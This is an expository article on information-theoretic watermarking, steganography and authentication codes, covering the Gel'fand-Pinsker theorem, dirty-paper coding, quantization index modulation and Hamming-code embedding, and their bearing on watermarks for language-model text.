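# Information-theoretic watermarking and authentication codes, and what they imply for language-model watermarks

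## What are watermarking, information hiding and authentication?

Information hiding means placing a message inside an ordinary object, such as a photograph, a recording or a page of text, while leaving the object fit for its normal use. Its two main branches are digital watermarking, where the message has to survive later changes to the object, and steganography, where only the intended reader should notice that a message exists. Message authentication, a related subject, lets a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody altered it on the way.

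Most of the theory was developed between 1974 and the late 2000s, mainly for images, sound and short data records. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have revived interest in it. Their developers can mark text as the model produces it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a project to do this at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He hoped to make it harder to commit academic plagiarism, mass-produce propaganda, or imitate someone's writing style to incriminate them.

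### Three tasks

In the late 1990s the DVD industry wanted players that would copy home videos freely but could not easily be used for commercial piracy. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, describe a proposal in which the player would read a mark in the video and act on it. Home videos would carry no mark, television broadcasts would carry one meaning "copy once only", and commercial films one meaning "never copy". Such a mark is called a watermark. Everyone may know that it is there, but a pirate should be unable to remove it without ruining the film. Maor and Merhav (2004), in *On Joint Information Embedding and Lossy Compression*, point out a conflict between keeping the mark invisible or inaudible and making it withstand both routine processing, such as compression, and deliberate attempts to destroy it.

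In a simple example of steganography, a spy receives a newspaper in which someone has marked certain letters with invisible ink. The scheme works as long as no censor has a reason to look closely, and it need not be robust. Petitcolas and colleagues retell a story from the First World War in which a censor changed a cablegram from "Father is dead" to "Father is deceased", and the recipient exposed the code by asking which of the two he was. The standard formal version of steganography is the prisoners' problem of Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, in which two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives the rule that the plan fails as soon as the warden detects any sign of a hidden message.

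*Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) illustrates authentication with a casino manager who under-reports the slot machines' takings and pockets the difference. To prevent this, the owner fits each machine with a device that combines the day's takings with a secret key and punches the result on a paper tape, which the manager mails to the owner. The manager knows the true takings and how the device works, and can swap the tape for another, but doesn't have the key. The owner has a duplicate of the key, and discovers the fraud if a forged tape corresponds to no possible takings under it. But if the manager can work out the key from the takings and the tape, the manager can forge a tape for any false figure. The manager can see both the takings and the tape, so nothing is hidden in the steganographic sense.

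People often run these tasks together, and the cost of doing so is clearest for watermarking and authentication. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, observed that an error-correcting code and an authentication code both add redundancy to a message but use it in opposite ways. The error-correcting code keeps likely alterations close to the original, so that the receiver can undo them. The authentication code scatters the alterations that an opponent would choose, so that the opponent cannot aim at one that the receiver will accept. A robust watermark belongs with the error-correcting code. It follows that a mark which survives editing cannot, by itself, show that nobody has edited the text. (There are also fragile watermarks, which break when someone changes the object too much. Petitcolas and colleagues mention them as a way of showing that nobody has doctored a photograph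 used as evidence in court.)

### Embedder, attacker, detector and key

The embedder combines a host signal (the existing image, sound or text) with a message and a key to produce a marked version. The detector later receives a version that may be damaged and uses the key to look for the mark. A zero-bit watermark shows only whether the mark is present, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a customer number. The attack channel is whatever happens to the marked version between embedding and detection, including ordinary compression as well as sabotage.

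Maor and Merhav call watermarking private when the detector also has the original host signal, and public when only the embedder has it. Public watermarking can never carry more information than private watermarking. *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*, by Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav, treats the public case as communication over a noisy channel, with the host signal as the channel's state, a random quantity that affects the output and that the sender knows. The Gel'fand-Pinsker theorem gives the amount of information such a channel can carry.

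The attacker's goal depends on the task. A watermark's attacker wants to erase the mark, while the warden in the prisoners' problem only has to suspect that a message is hidden. An authentication code's attacker wants the receiver to accept a false message, and can either send one before any genuine message has appeared (impersonation) or intercept a genuine one and replace it (substitution). Analyses of all three tasks usually assume that the opponent knows the whole method and only the key is secret, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down for ciphers in 1883.

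### Measuring information and error

The theorems use a small stock of quantities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

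*Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty which a second quantity removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. Suppose that a sender puts a fair bit X on a noisy line, which flips one bit in ten, and that Y comes out at the other end. Someone who sees Y still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If X and Y are independent, it is zero.

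*Channel capacity* is the largest number of bits per symbol that a sender can transmit with an error probability that tends to zero as the blocks grow longer. For a channel that acts on each symbol separately and has no state, it equals the largest mutual information between input and output that the sender can get by varying how often each input is used. On the noisy line, the best choice is to use 0 and 1 equally often, which gives a capacity of 0.531. With a good code, a thousand uses of the line can therefore carry a little over 500 bits almost without error. The obvious code, which sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote, is much worse because it carries only a third of a bit per symbol and still gets 2.8% of the bits wrong. Capacity describes long blocks, and on a short block even the best code may fall well below it.

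Two further quantities compare probability distributions. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads three times in four. Their *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here ½(¼ + ¼) = ¼. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Their *relative entropy* is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

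which comes to 0.208 bits for the two coins. Swapping P and Q gives 0.189, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal.

Both quantities matter for detection because detection is a *hypothesis test*. The detector chooses between H₀, "the coin is fair", and H₁, "the coin is biased". A type I error means choosing H₁ when H₀ is true. For a watermark detector, this is a false positive, in which unmarked text is declared marked. A type II error means choosing H₀ when H₁ is true, which for a watermark detector means missing a mark. Suppose the detector sees one toss and chooses H₁ if it lands heads. It makes a type I error with probability ½ and a type II error with probability ¼. The sum is ¾, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance, and no rule based on a single toss can have a smaller sum.

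With 100 tosses and the rule "biased if there are at least 63 heads", the two error probabilities fall to about 0.6% and 0.3%. By Stein's lemma, which Cachin reviews, if the tester fixes a ceiling on the probability of a type I error, the smallest possible probability of a type II error shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses n, roughly as 2 to the power −nD(P‖Q) for large n. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) therefore indicates how much data a test needs. When the tester knows both distributions, the best rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. For the coins, this amounts to counting heads.

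### Tokens and next-token distributions

A language model generates text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and Aaronson puts the number of different tokens available to OpenAI's GPT models at about 100,000. At each step the model computes a *next-token distribution*, the probability of each possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability of a complete text as the product of these step-by-step probabilities.

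A language model samples each token at random, so a watermark can use a secret key, shared by the embedder and detector, to make some of those random choices. If two tokens are equally likely, for example, a bit of the key can pick between them. The choice looks like a fair coin flip to a reader without the key, but the detector can check whether the choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

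In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a write-up of a talk from October 2025, Aaronson says people found it counterintuitive that the method leaves the model's token probabilities alone and changes only how the software uses them. *ArcMark* (2026), a scheme for embedding multi-bit messages, makes this a formal condition. Whatever the message, each token's distribution, averaged over the shared random values, must be the one the model gave it. A watermark with this property is called *distortion-free*.

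The entropy of the model's next-token distribution limits how much the key can influence the text. The entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one token has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. It is close to zero throughout a list of the first hundred prime numbers, because a competent model has only one good continuation at every step.

### Timeline

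- **1958:** Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, found the capacity of a channel whose state the sender learns one symbol at a time.
- **1974:** Kuznetsov and Tsybakov introduced the version in which the sender knows the whole sequence of states in advance. As Keshet and colleagues explain, a computer memory with stuck cells is an example, since one can locate the bad cells before writing. Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane published their casino problem in the same year.
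- **1980:** Gel'fand and Pinsker found the capacity for a state known in advance.
- **1983–84:** Max Costa showed that, with Gaussian noise, interference that the sender knows beforehand need not reduce capacity at all, a result known as "writing on dirty paper". Simmons posed the prisoners' problem and derived lower bounds on an opponent's chance of deceiving a receiver.
- **1998–2008:** Information theorists took up watermarking and steganography in earnest. Publications on digital watermarking had risen from 2 in 1992 to 103 in 1998, by the count in Petitcolas and colleagues' survey, yet Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, still saw formidable obstacles to a general theory. Cachin presented a first version of his model that year. In 2003 Moulin and O'Sullivan, in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, analysed the problem with a hider,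 an attacker and a receiver.
- **2022:** Aaronson described the OpenAI prototype. OpenAI never deployed it.
- **2024:** Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, which marks text during generation, in *Nature*, and released the tool as open source, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).
- **2026:** Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, found the exact capacity of a multi-bit watermark in a model of language generation that works on blocks of tokens. He and colleagues derived the smallest achievable probability of missing a zero-bit watermark under a limit on false positives.

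### What the classical theorems assumed

The older results start from a host signal that already exists, whereas a language model adds the mark as it composes the text. The older results also tend to assume known statistics, but a detector of language-model watermarks may be given unmarked text by any human author, in any style. He et al. therefore require a low false-positive rate for every possible source of unmarked text, and under this requirement the ordinary likelihood-ratio test is no longer the optimal detector.

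The information-theoretic models also allowed only limited attacks. Maor and Merhav, for instance, let the attacker distort each symbol separately, with fixed probabilities. Someone who wants to remove a watermark from a text can have a second model paraphrase all of it, and Aaronson conceded in 2022 that the OpenAI scheme would not survive this. The remaining difficulty is key reuse. The casino owner visits from time to time to change the key generator, whereas a company that marks millions of answers would like to keep using the same key.

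It is not obvious how much of the classical theory still applies when a model writes the text. Its theorems assumed a given signal, known statistics, limited attacks and fresh keys. He et al. place the marking of text during generation outside the theory's scope, but Guo et al. obtained their capacity partly with Gel'fand and Pinsker's classical techniques.

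## How can a sender code around a disturbance that only the sender knows?

A sender sometimes knows in advance about a disturbance that the receiver cannot identify. Between 1958 and 1983, information theorists found a method for this case in which every message has many possible codewords and the sender picks one that suits the disturbance. This works better than describing the disturbance to the receiver, because the description takes up room that the message needs. In some cases, the sender can send as much as if the receiver also knew the disturbance.

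### Memory with stuck cells

*Coding in a Memory with Defective Cells* (Kuznetsov and Tsybakov, 1974) studies a computer memory in which some cells are stuck, meaning that they always return the same bit, whatever the computer writes to them. The computer can find these cells before storing data by writing ones everywhere and reading the memory back, then doing the same with zeros. Whoever reads the memory later sees its contents but doesn't know which cells are stuck.

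Suppose one of seven memory cells is stuck at a fixed value, and the writer knows which cell and what value. The writer plans to put a 0 in the first cell and six message bits in the others. If the stuck cell disagrees with the bit meant for it, the writer inverts all seven bits before writing them, so that the two agree. The reader inverts the bits back if the first cell holds a 1. This stores six bits wherever the defect lies. A writer who doesn't know which cell is stuck needs an error-correcting code, and the best one for seven cells, the Hamming code, stores only four bits. Kuznetsov and Tsybakov found that, in general, codes for known defects are less redundant than error-correcting codes.

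The method extends to many defects. Suppose 20 of 100 cells are stuck. Before anyone knows which ones, the writer and the reader agree on a random sorting of all 2^100 possible contents into 2^75 groups, one for each 75-bit message. Of these contents, 2^80 match the stuck cells, so each group holds about 32 of them on average. The chance that a particular group holds none is about 1 in 80 trillion. The writer therefore looks in the message's group for contents that match the stuck cells and stores them. Every cell then returns what the writer wrote, so the reader only has to look up which group the contents belong to.

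That is 75 bits in 100 cells. With longer memories, the rate can get as close to 0.8 bits per cell as one likes, or to 1 − p when a fraction p of the cells is stuck. No method can beat this, because the stuck cells would carry no information even if the reader knew where they were. Sending the reader a list of the stuck cells would take h(0.2) = 0.722 bits per cell, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That would leave less than 0.08 bits per cell for the message.

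The writer's advantage depends on knowing all the defects in advance. A writer who learns the state of each cell only on reaching it, and must fill it before looking at the next, does no better than one who knows nothing about the defects. Learning that the current cell is stuck doesn't help, because nothing written to it has any effect. If cells stick at 0 and at 1 equally often, half of the stuck cells hold the right bit by chance, and the memory behaves like a noisy line that flips a fraction p/2 of the bits. Its capacity is 1 − h(p/2). For p = 0.2 this is 0.531 bits per cell, compared with 0.8 for a writer who knows all the defects in advance.

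### Shannon's strategies

Shannon's 1958 result concerns causal knowledge, where the sender learns the state one symbol at a time. He built codewords out of instructions, which he called strategies, instead of symbols. A strategy specifies what to transmit for each possible value of the current state. If the state and the input are both single bits, there are four strategies: always send 0, always send 1, copy the state, and send its opposite. A codeword is a sequence of strategies, and the sender applies each one to the state at that time.

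The receiver sees only the outputs. From the receiver's side the strategy T is simply the input of an ordinary channel without a state, so the capacity is

C = max I(T;Y),

where the maximum is over the frequencies with which the sender uses the strategies, chosen independently of the state. With k input symbols and m states there are k^m strategies, which soon becomes unmanageable, although Keshet and colleagues note that a code never needs more of them than there are output symbols.

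Causal knowledge of the disturbance can greatly increase capacity. Permuter and Tamo (2009), in *Lecture 9*, describe a channel that adds two bits to the sender's bit, modulo 2: a state S that the sender knows, and noise Z that equals 1 with probability q. If S is a fair coin and the sender ignores it, the output is random whatever the sender transmits, so the capacity is zero. But the sender can add S to each code bit before transmission, so that the two copies of S cancel. This leaves only the noise, and the capacity is 1 − h(q). In terms of strategies, the sender uses "copy" for a code bit of 0 and "opposite" for a 1.

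Knowing the disturbance can raise capacity by more bits than the sender learns. Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* describes a channel with 2N input symbols that delivers only even symbols or only odd ones, depending on a coin toss for each transmission, and erases the rest. With 2,046 input symbols, a sender who knows each toss can convey 10 bits per transmission, while one who doesn't can convey about 5.5. The benefit of knowing the toss grows without limit as N grows. In contrast, the paper proves that giving the receiver one extra bit of information per transmission raises capacity by at most one bit.

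### The Gel'fand-Pinsker theorem

Kuznetsov and Tsybakov had codes for non-causal knowledge, where the sender has the whole sequence of states in advance, but no general capacity formula. Gel'fand and Pinsker supplied it. Let the states be independent draws from a known distribution p(s), and let the channel treat each symbol separately, with the output Y depending on the input X and the state S. Then

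C = max [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)],

where the maximum is over the choice of a conditional distribution p(u|s) and a function x(u,s).

U is an auxiliary variable that is neither transmitted nor received. Cover and Chiang (2002), in *Duality Between Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion With Two-Sided State Information*, describe it as a fictitious input. The codewords are sequences of U-values, and the function x(u,s) turns each U-value into an actual input once the state is known. If the sender could use every codeword regardless of the state, the rate would be I(U;Y), as on an ordinary channel. But the codeword has to fit the state according to p(u|s), and only a fraction of about 2^(−nI(U;S)) of the codewords fit a given state sequence of length n, which is why I(U;S) is subtracted from the rate. Jafar interprets this term as the overhead of conveying to the receiver how the sender has adapted.

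In the stuck memory, U is the bit the reader will see. It equals the stuck value in a stuck cell and is a fair coin toss in a working cell. The reader sees U exactly, so I(U;Y) = 1. The state determines U in a fraction p of the cells and is independent of it in the rest, so I(U;S) = p. The difference I(U;Y) − I(U;S) is 1 − p.

The formula also handles cases where the right code is hard to guess. Suppose 20% of the cells are still stuck, and each working cell flips its bit with probability 0.1. If the codeword must match every stuck cell, the formula gives 0.398 bits per cell. *Non-Asymptotic and Second-Order Achievability Bounds for Coding With Side-Information* (2013) gives a better choice, in which the codeword differs from the stuck cells one time in ten. The reader already has to tolerate that error rate in the working cells, and the looser requirement makes a fitting codeword easier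 to find. The rate rises to 0.8 × 0.531 = 0.425 bits per cell, exactly what the memory could hold if the reader also knew the defects.

Shannon's result is the special case in which U must be independent of S, so the subtracted term is zero. Each value of U corresponds to a strategy, the function that maps s to x(u,s). A causal sender can react to the present state but can't choose a codeword to fit future states.

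### The binning proof

Sorting the memory contents into groups was a simple example of binning, where each message has a bin of codewords and the sender picks one that fits the state. In the general proof, a codeword fits the state if the two sequences are *jointly typical*, meaning that each pair of symbols occurs in them about as often as their joint distribution predicts. Permuter and Tamo prove that the rate in the theorem is achievable as follows, where ε is a small margin.

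1. The sender and the receiver fix p(u|s) and x(u,s). They draw 2^(n(I(U;Y) − ε)) random codewords of length n, choosing each symbol from the overall distribution of U.
2. They deal the codewords at random into 2^(nR) bins, one for each message, where R = I(U;Y) − I(U;S) − 2ε. Each bin receives about 2^(n(I(U;S) + ε)) codewords.
3. To send a message, the sender searches its bin for a codeword that is jointly typical with the state sequence, and transmits x(u,s) symbol by symbol.
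4. The receiver searches the entire codebook for a codeword that is jointly typical with the output, and announces the bin in which it lies.

Three things can go wrong. The bin may contain no fitting codeword. A random codeword fits the states with probability of about 2^(−nI(U;S)), and the bin holds 2^(nε) times as many codewords as it takes to expect one success, so this failure becomes vanishingly rare as n grows. The channel may also behave so oddly that the right codeword doesn't look typical with the output, which the law of large numbers makes unlikely. Finally, a codeword from another bin may look typical with the output by accident. Each does so with probability of about 2^(−nI(U;Y)), and because the codebook has slightly fewer than 2^(nI(U;Y)) entries, the total risk vanishes too, provided that the test for typicality is strict enough. (A mix-up between two codewords in the same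 bin does no harm, since both stand for the same message.)

The receiver can tell apart about 2^(nI(U;Y)) codewords, and each message needs about 2^(nI(U;S)) of them, so the code can carry about 2^(n[I(U;Y) − I(U;S)]) messages, a rate of I(U;Y) − I(U;S).

### Why no code can do better

The other half of the theorem, the converse, has to cover every conceivable code, including codes without bins. Its main difficulty is to find a U in a code that nobody designed with one. Let M be the message. For each position i, Gel'fand and Pinsker's choice is

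Uᵢ = (M, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁…Sₙ),

that is, the message, the outputs before i and the states after i. If the receiver can recover the message almost without error, nR exceeds I(M;Y₁…Yₙ) by a negligible amount at most. Splitting this quantity up position by position and adding the future states gives

nR ≤ Σ [I(Uᵢ;Yᵢ) − I(Sᵢ₊₁…Sₙ; Yᵢ | M, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)],

apart from the same negligible amount. The subtracted terms measure how much each output depends on later states, given the message and the earlier outputs. Csiszár's sum identity allows one to count the same dependence from the other end, as how much each state has in common with earlier outputs, given the message and the later states. Both totals break up into identical pieces, one for each pair of an earlier output and a later state. Since the states are independent of each other and of the message, the second total equals Σ I(Uᵢ;Sᵢ). Hence

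nR ≤ Σ [I(Uᵢ;Yᵢ) − I(Uᵢ;Sᵢ)] ≤ nC.

The theorem can take x to be a fixed function of u and s because choosing x at random would not raise capacity. For a fixed p(u|s), I(U;Y) is a convex function of the probabilities with which the sender picks x, so its maximum lies at an extreme point, where those probabilities are all 0 or 1. Keshet and colleagues add that the bound still holds if the receiver reports every output back to the sender. Such feedback can simplify the code but can't raise capacity.

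### Searching a bin without trying every codeword

The proof shows that good codes exist without giving a usable one. In the memory with 20 stuck cells, a random entry in the bin agrees with the defects with probability 2^(−20), so the writer has to try about a million entries. With 1,000 cells and 200 stuck, the writer has to try about 10^60. The codebook and the receiver's search through it also grow exponentially.

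Structure can replace the search by algebra. Suppose that the reader of the 100 cells obtains each of the 75 message bits by adding up a fixed selection of cells modulo 2. All the contents that give the same 75 sums form a bin, and nobody needs to list them. The writer has 75 linear equations to satisfy and 80 working cells to satisfy them with, a problem that a computer solves almost instantly by elimination. (The seven-cell code works in the same way: each of its bins holds a word and its inverse.)

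This convenience makes the scheme less reliable. If the selections are random, there is about a 3% chance that some message has no solution, whereas an unstructured bin failed once in 80 trillion cases. Cutting the message to 65 bits reduces that chance to about 1 in 30,000. Tsybakov (1975), in *Additive Group Codes for Defect Correction*, found a similar trade-off soon after the original paper. His group codes are asymptotically worse than the best nonlinear codes but easier to encode and decode.

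Noise makes the design harder because the codebook must then meet two requirements. Caire and Shamai, in *Writing on Dirty Tape with LDPC Codes*, explain that the codebook as a whole must be a good channel code, with entries far enough apart for the receiver to distinguish them. Each bin must also be a good quantizer, with an entry close to any state sequence that may occur. Cover and Chiang point to shifted copies of a regular code or lattice as a practical way to meet both requirements.

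For the noisy memory with stuck cells, *Non-Asymptotic and Second-Order Achievability Bounds for Coding With Side-Information* compares the rate that its coding bound guarantees on finite blocks with the best rate possible when the reader knows the defects. The guaranteed rate is lower, although both approach the same capacity as blocks get longer. The reader's ignorance may reduce the best achievable rate on short blocks, but the comparison doesn't prove this, since a better code might close the gap.

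### Writing on dirty paper

The most famous application of the theorem concerns a page covered in spots of dirt. The writer can see the spots, but the reader can't tell dirt from ink. Costa (1983), in *Writing on dirty paper*, modelled this as

Y = X + S + Z,

where S is Gaussian interference with variance Q, which the sender knows in advance, and Z is Gaussian noise with variance N, which nobody knows. The sender's average power, the mean of X², may not exceed P.

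If the sender doesn't know S either, the interference acts as additional noise and the capacity is ½ log(1 + P/(N + Q)). With P = N = 1 and Q = 100, this is about 0.007 bits per symbol. A sender who knows S still can't cancel it by subtracting it before transmission, because that would take a power of 100 and the sender has 1. Using all of that power for cancellation would reduce the interference from 100 to 81 and leave none for the message.

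Costa applied the Gel'fand-Pinsker formula instead. Let X be Gaussian with variance P and independent of S, and let U = X + aS for a number a still to be chosen. The two terms are

I(U;S) = ½ log [(P + a²Q)/P],

I(U;Y) = ½ log [(P + a²Q)(P + Q + N)/D],

where D = PQ(1 − a)² + N(P + a²Q) is the determinant of the covariance matrix of U and Y. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

R(a) = ½ log [P(P + Q + N)/D].

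The rate is highest where D is smallest. Setting the derivative of D to zero gives Na = P(1 − a), so that a = P/(P + N). At this value D equals PN(P + Q + N)/(P + N), everything involving Q cancels, and

C = ½ log(1 + P/N).

A receiver who knew S could subtract it and would get this same rate, so no code can do better. In the numerical example, where a = ½, I(U;Y) is 2.85 bits and I(U;S) is 2.35 bits. The capacity is the difference, 0.5 bits per symbol, which is about 70 times the rate the sender gets by treating the interference as noise.

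The value of a matters. Choosing a = 1, which amounts to steering X + S itself towards a codeword, gives 0.007 bits in this example, no better than ignoring S altogether. The receiver multiplies Y by a and looks for a nearby codeword, and the discrepancy between the two is

U − aY = X − a(X + Z).

Its variance, (1 − a)²P + a²N, is smallest when a = P/(P + N). The same expression gives a shorter proof. With this value of a, the discrepancy is independent of X + Z, and it does not involve S, so it is independent of the output and the interference together. Someone who has seen Y therefore learns nothing more about S from U. When that holds, I(U;Y) − I(U;S) equals I(U;Y|S), the rate when the receiver also knows S. Keshet and colleagues point out that this argument does not assume that S is Gaussian, so the theorem extends to many other kinds of interference.

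Capacity doesn't depend on Q, but the size of the random codebook does. In the example each bin needs about 2^(2.35n) codewords, and with Q = 10,000 it would need 2^(5.64n). Lattice codes avoid this growth by working with remainders. Suppose the sender wants to convey the number 1 and both sides count modulo 4. If the interference is 37.3, the sender transmits −0.3 to make the total 37, which is 1 more than a multiple of 4. The receiver removes the multiple of 4 and is left with 1, plus noise. Stronger interference would change the multiple but never require a transmission larger than 2 in magnitude.

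Erez, Shamai and Zamir's full scheme scales both S and Y by a. It also adds a random offset that the sender and receiver share, which makes the transmitted signal uniformly distributed whatever the interference. The scheme reaches Costa's capacity for any interference sequence by replacing the intervals of length 4 with the cells of a good lattice in many dimensions.

### What is advance knowledge worth?

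The lattice scheme also works in one dimension, as in the example with remainders, and the sender needs only the present value of S. Information theorists call this causal version of Costa's problem "writing on dirty tape". No closed formula for its capacity is known, but when the interference is strong and the signal-to-noise ratio is high, the capacity lost relative to dirty paper tends to ½ log(2πe/12), or about 0.254 bits per symbol. If P is 1,000 times N, dirty paper carries 4.98 bits per symbol, so the loss is about 5%. Caire and Shamai observe that a lattice in k dimensions suits a sender who sees the interference in blocks of k symbols. Lattices in more dimensions can recover more of the 0.254 bits.

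The loss is proportionally larger in another of their examples. The channel adds the bits S and Z to the sender's bit, where S is a fair coin and Z equals 1 one time in ten, and the sender may transmit a 1 in at most 30% of the positions. Without any knowledge of S, the capacity is zero. Causal knowledge raises it to 0.319 bits per symbol, and non-causal knowledge to 0.412. If the receiver also knew S, the capacity would be 0.456, so the receiver's ignorance lowers the capacity here, unlike on dirty paper. The causal sender has to use the "copy" and "opposite" strategies in 60% of the positions and send zeros in the rest, which give the receiver no information. The non-causal sender can search a bin for a codeword that already resembles the state sequence and needs few changes.

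Jafar proves that if the receiver has no information about the state, non-causal knowledge raises capacity by at most H(S) bits per symbol over causal knowledge. The proof considers what happens if the receiver is also told the state. This raises capacity by at most H(S), and once the receiver knows everything the sender knows, causal and non-causal knowledge are equally good. The limit can be very loose. For the memory with 20% stuck cells, it is 0.922 bits, while the true difference is 0.269. It is tighter when the state changes slowly. In Jafar's example, the sender repeatedly loses the channel to random symbols for N symbols at a time, and the difference is at most 1/N.

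In watermarking, the host signal is the embedder's state. *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information* (Moulin and Wang, 2004) dates this connection to the late 1990s. The embedder's side of this gap depends on when the host signal exists. Someone who marks a finished photograph has all of it in advance, whereas a language model that writes token by token does not yet have the rest of its text.

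## How did Gel'fand-Pinsker coding become the theory of watermarking?

Someone who marks a photograph is in much the same position as Costa's writer, with the picture in place of the dirt. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, spell out the translation. Let S be the host signal, E the change that the embedder makes, and Z any later change by an attacker or by ordinary processing. The decoder, which recovers the message, receives

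Y = S + E + Z.

The host S is the channel's state, the embedding change E is its input, and the attack is the channel. A limit on how much the embedder may alter the host is a limit on the power of E. The paper's acknowledgements thank the information theorist Amos Lapidoth for pointing out Costa's article, which already gave the capacity for Gaussian noise. If the mean squared embedding change is P and the noise has variance N, a watermark can carry ½ log(1 + P/N) bits per host sample, however strong the host is.

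### Does the decoder have the original?

A film studio can use private watermarking because it can check a suspicious copy against its own master. A DVD player doesn't have the original, so it needs public watermarking. Let X = S + E be the marked copy. The private capacity is the maximum of I(X;Y|S), and the code needs no bins. The public capacity is Gel'fand and Pinsker's maximum of I(U;Y) − I(U;S), with the added constraint that the embedding must keep within the distortion limit.

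For any given embedding strategy,

I(U;Y) − I(U;S) = I(X;Y|S) − I(U;S|Y).

The last term is therefore the rate lost because the decoder doesn't have the host. It measures how much more the codeword U would reveal about the host to someone who already has the damaged copy. Barron, Chen and Wornell (2003), in *The Duality Between Information Embedding and Source Coding With Side Information*, show that the two capacities are equal only if a single strategy is best for both cases and makes this term zero. Gaussian hosts with Gaussian noise meet that condition, but binary hosts with noise generally do not. Moulin and Wang also treat a "semiblind" case, in which the decoder has a degraded version of the host, such as a compressed copy.

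### One bit in a pixel

Suppose a pixel has brightness 101 and is to carry one bit. The embedder and the decoder both treat multiples of 8 (96, 104 and so on) as 0, and the values halfway between them (100, 108 and so on) as 1. The embedder changes 101 to the nearest value that stands for the bit, which is 104 for a 0 and 100 for a 1. The decoder finds the value of either kind nearest to the brightness it receives and reads off the bit, without needing to know the original brightness. Values that stand for different bits are at least 4 apart, so the bit survives any disturbance smaller than 2. A disturbance of 3 could turn 104 into 107, which the decoder would read as a 1.

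This is *quantization index modulation*, or QIM, with a step of 8. A quantizer rounds a number to the nearest member of a fixed set, and here the message determines which quantizer the embedder uses. The two sets are the bins of the previous section. Each set has members spaced 8 apart along the whole brightness scale, so the host is always within 4 of a member. If the brightness is spread evenly between the steps, the mean squared change is 8²/12, or 5.33.

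Additive spread spectrum, a popular method at the time, instead adds a faint pseudorandom pattern without regard to the host. In the simplest version, the embedder might add 2 to the pixel for a 0 and subtract 2 for a 1. A decoder that receives 103 then can't distinguish a host of 101 carrying a 0 from a host of 105 carrying a 1, even if nobody has altered the marked picture. Spreading the bit over many pixels helps, but the host still acts as noise. Chen and Wornell calculate that when the host is 1,000 times as strong as the channel noise, a form of QIM gives the decoder a signal-to-noise ratio about 750 times that of spread spectrum, for the same average change to the host.

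An older method overwrites low-order bits of the host. To get the same safety margin of 2, it would divide the scale into cells of width 8 and move each pixel to one of two values in its own cell, such as 98 or 102 in the cell from 96 to 104. A pixel at 103 might have to move to 98, a change of 5, although 106 in the next cell encodes the same bit and is only 3 away. Keeping every pixel in its own cell raises the mean squared change from 5.33 to 9.33.

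The three methods differ even more if there is no secret key and the attacker knows everything except the original host. If the mark is in the low-order bits, the attacker can replace each value with the centre of its cell, which erases the mark and on average brings the picture closer to the original. If the mark is an additive pattern, the attacker can decode the message and subtract the pattern, which restores the original exactly. But a QIM value is already the attacker's best estimate of the original pixel. To destroy the bit, the attacker has to change that value by at least 2, which raises the mean squared distance from the original to at least 9.33.

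Plain QIM does not quite reach Costa's capacity. At low rates it may need up to e (about 2.7) times as much embedding distortion as the best possible scheme, although the gap closes at high rates. To remove the gap, the embedder can use a larger step and move each pixel only part of the way to its target. With a step of 16, the nearest target for a 0 from a pixel value of 101 is 96, and moving halfway gives 98.5. The mean squared change is still 5.33, but the targets for 0 and 1 are now 8 apart instead of 4. The remaining half of the distance acts as extra noise and can use up a single pixel's whole safety margin, so the method needs error-correcting codes that spread the message over many pixels. The best fraction to move is P/(P + N), the value of a in Costa's proof, and with suitable codes the method then attains capacity.

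This refinement depends on keeping the quantizers secret. An attacker who knows them can see that 98.5 was moved toward 96, double its distance from 96, and recover the original 101. Chen and Wornell call the method "maximally suboptimal" against such an attacker, and suggest plain QIM as a compromise for systems without keys.

### Three bits in seven

The Hamming code gives a neater example for binary hosts. Each position in a seven-bit host has a number from 1 to 7, written in binary as 001 to 111. The decoder adds the numbers of all positions that hold a 1, digit by digit modulo 2, and the three-digit result is the message.

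Suppose the host is 1011001. It has ones in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, which are 001, 011, 100 and 111 in binary, and their sum is 001. The embedder wants the sum to be 110. The difference between 001 and 110 is 111, binary for 7, so the embedder flips the seventh bit. The marked word is 1011000, and its sum is 001 + 011 + 100 = 110. Every difference from 001 to 111 is the binary form of exactly one position, so a single flip is always enough. If the difference is 000, the embedder changes nothing.

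With all eight messages equally likely, the embedder changes one bit seven times out of eight, an average of 0.125 changes per host bit. The rate is 3/7, or 0.429 message bits per host bit. Overwriting some of the host bits with message bits would change half of the overwritten bits on average, so the same distortion would give a rate of only 0.25.

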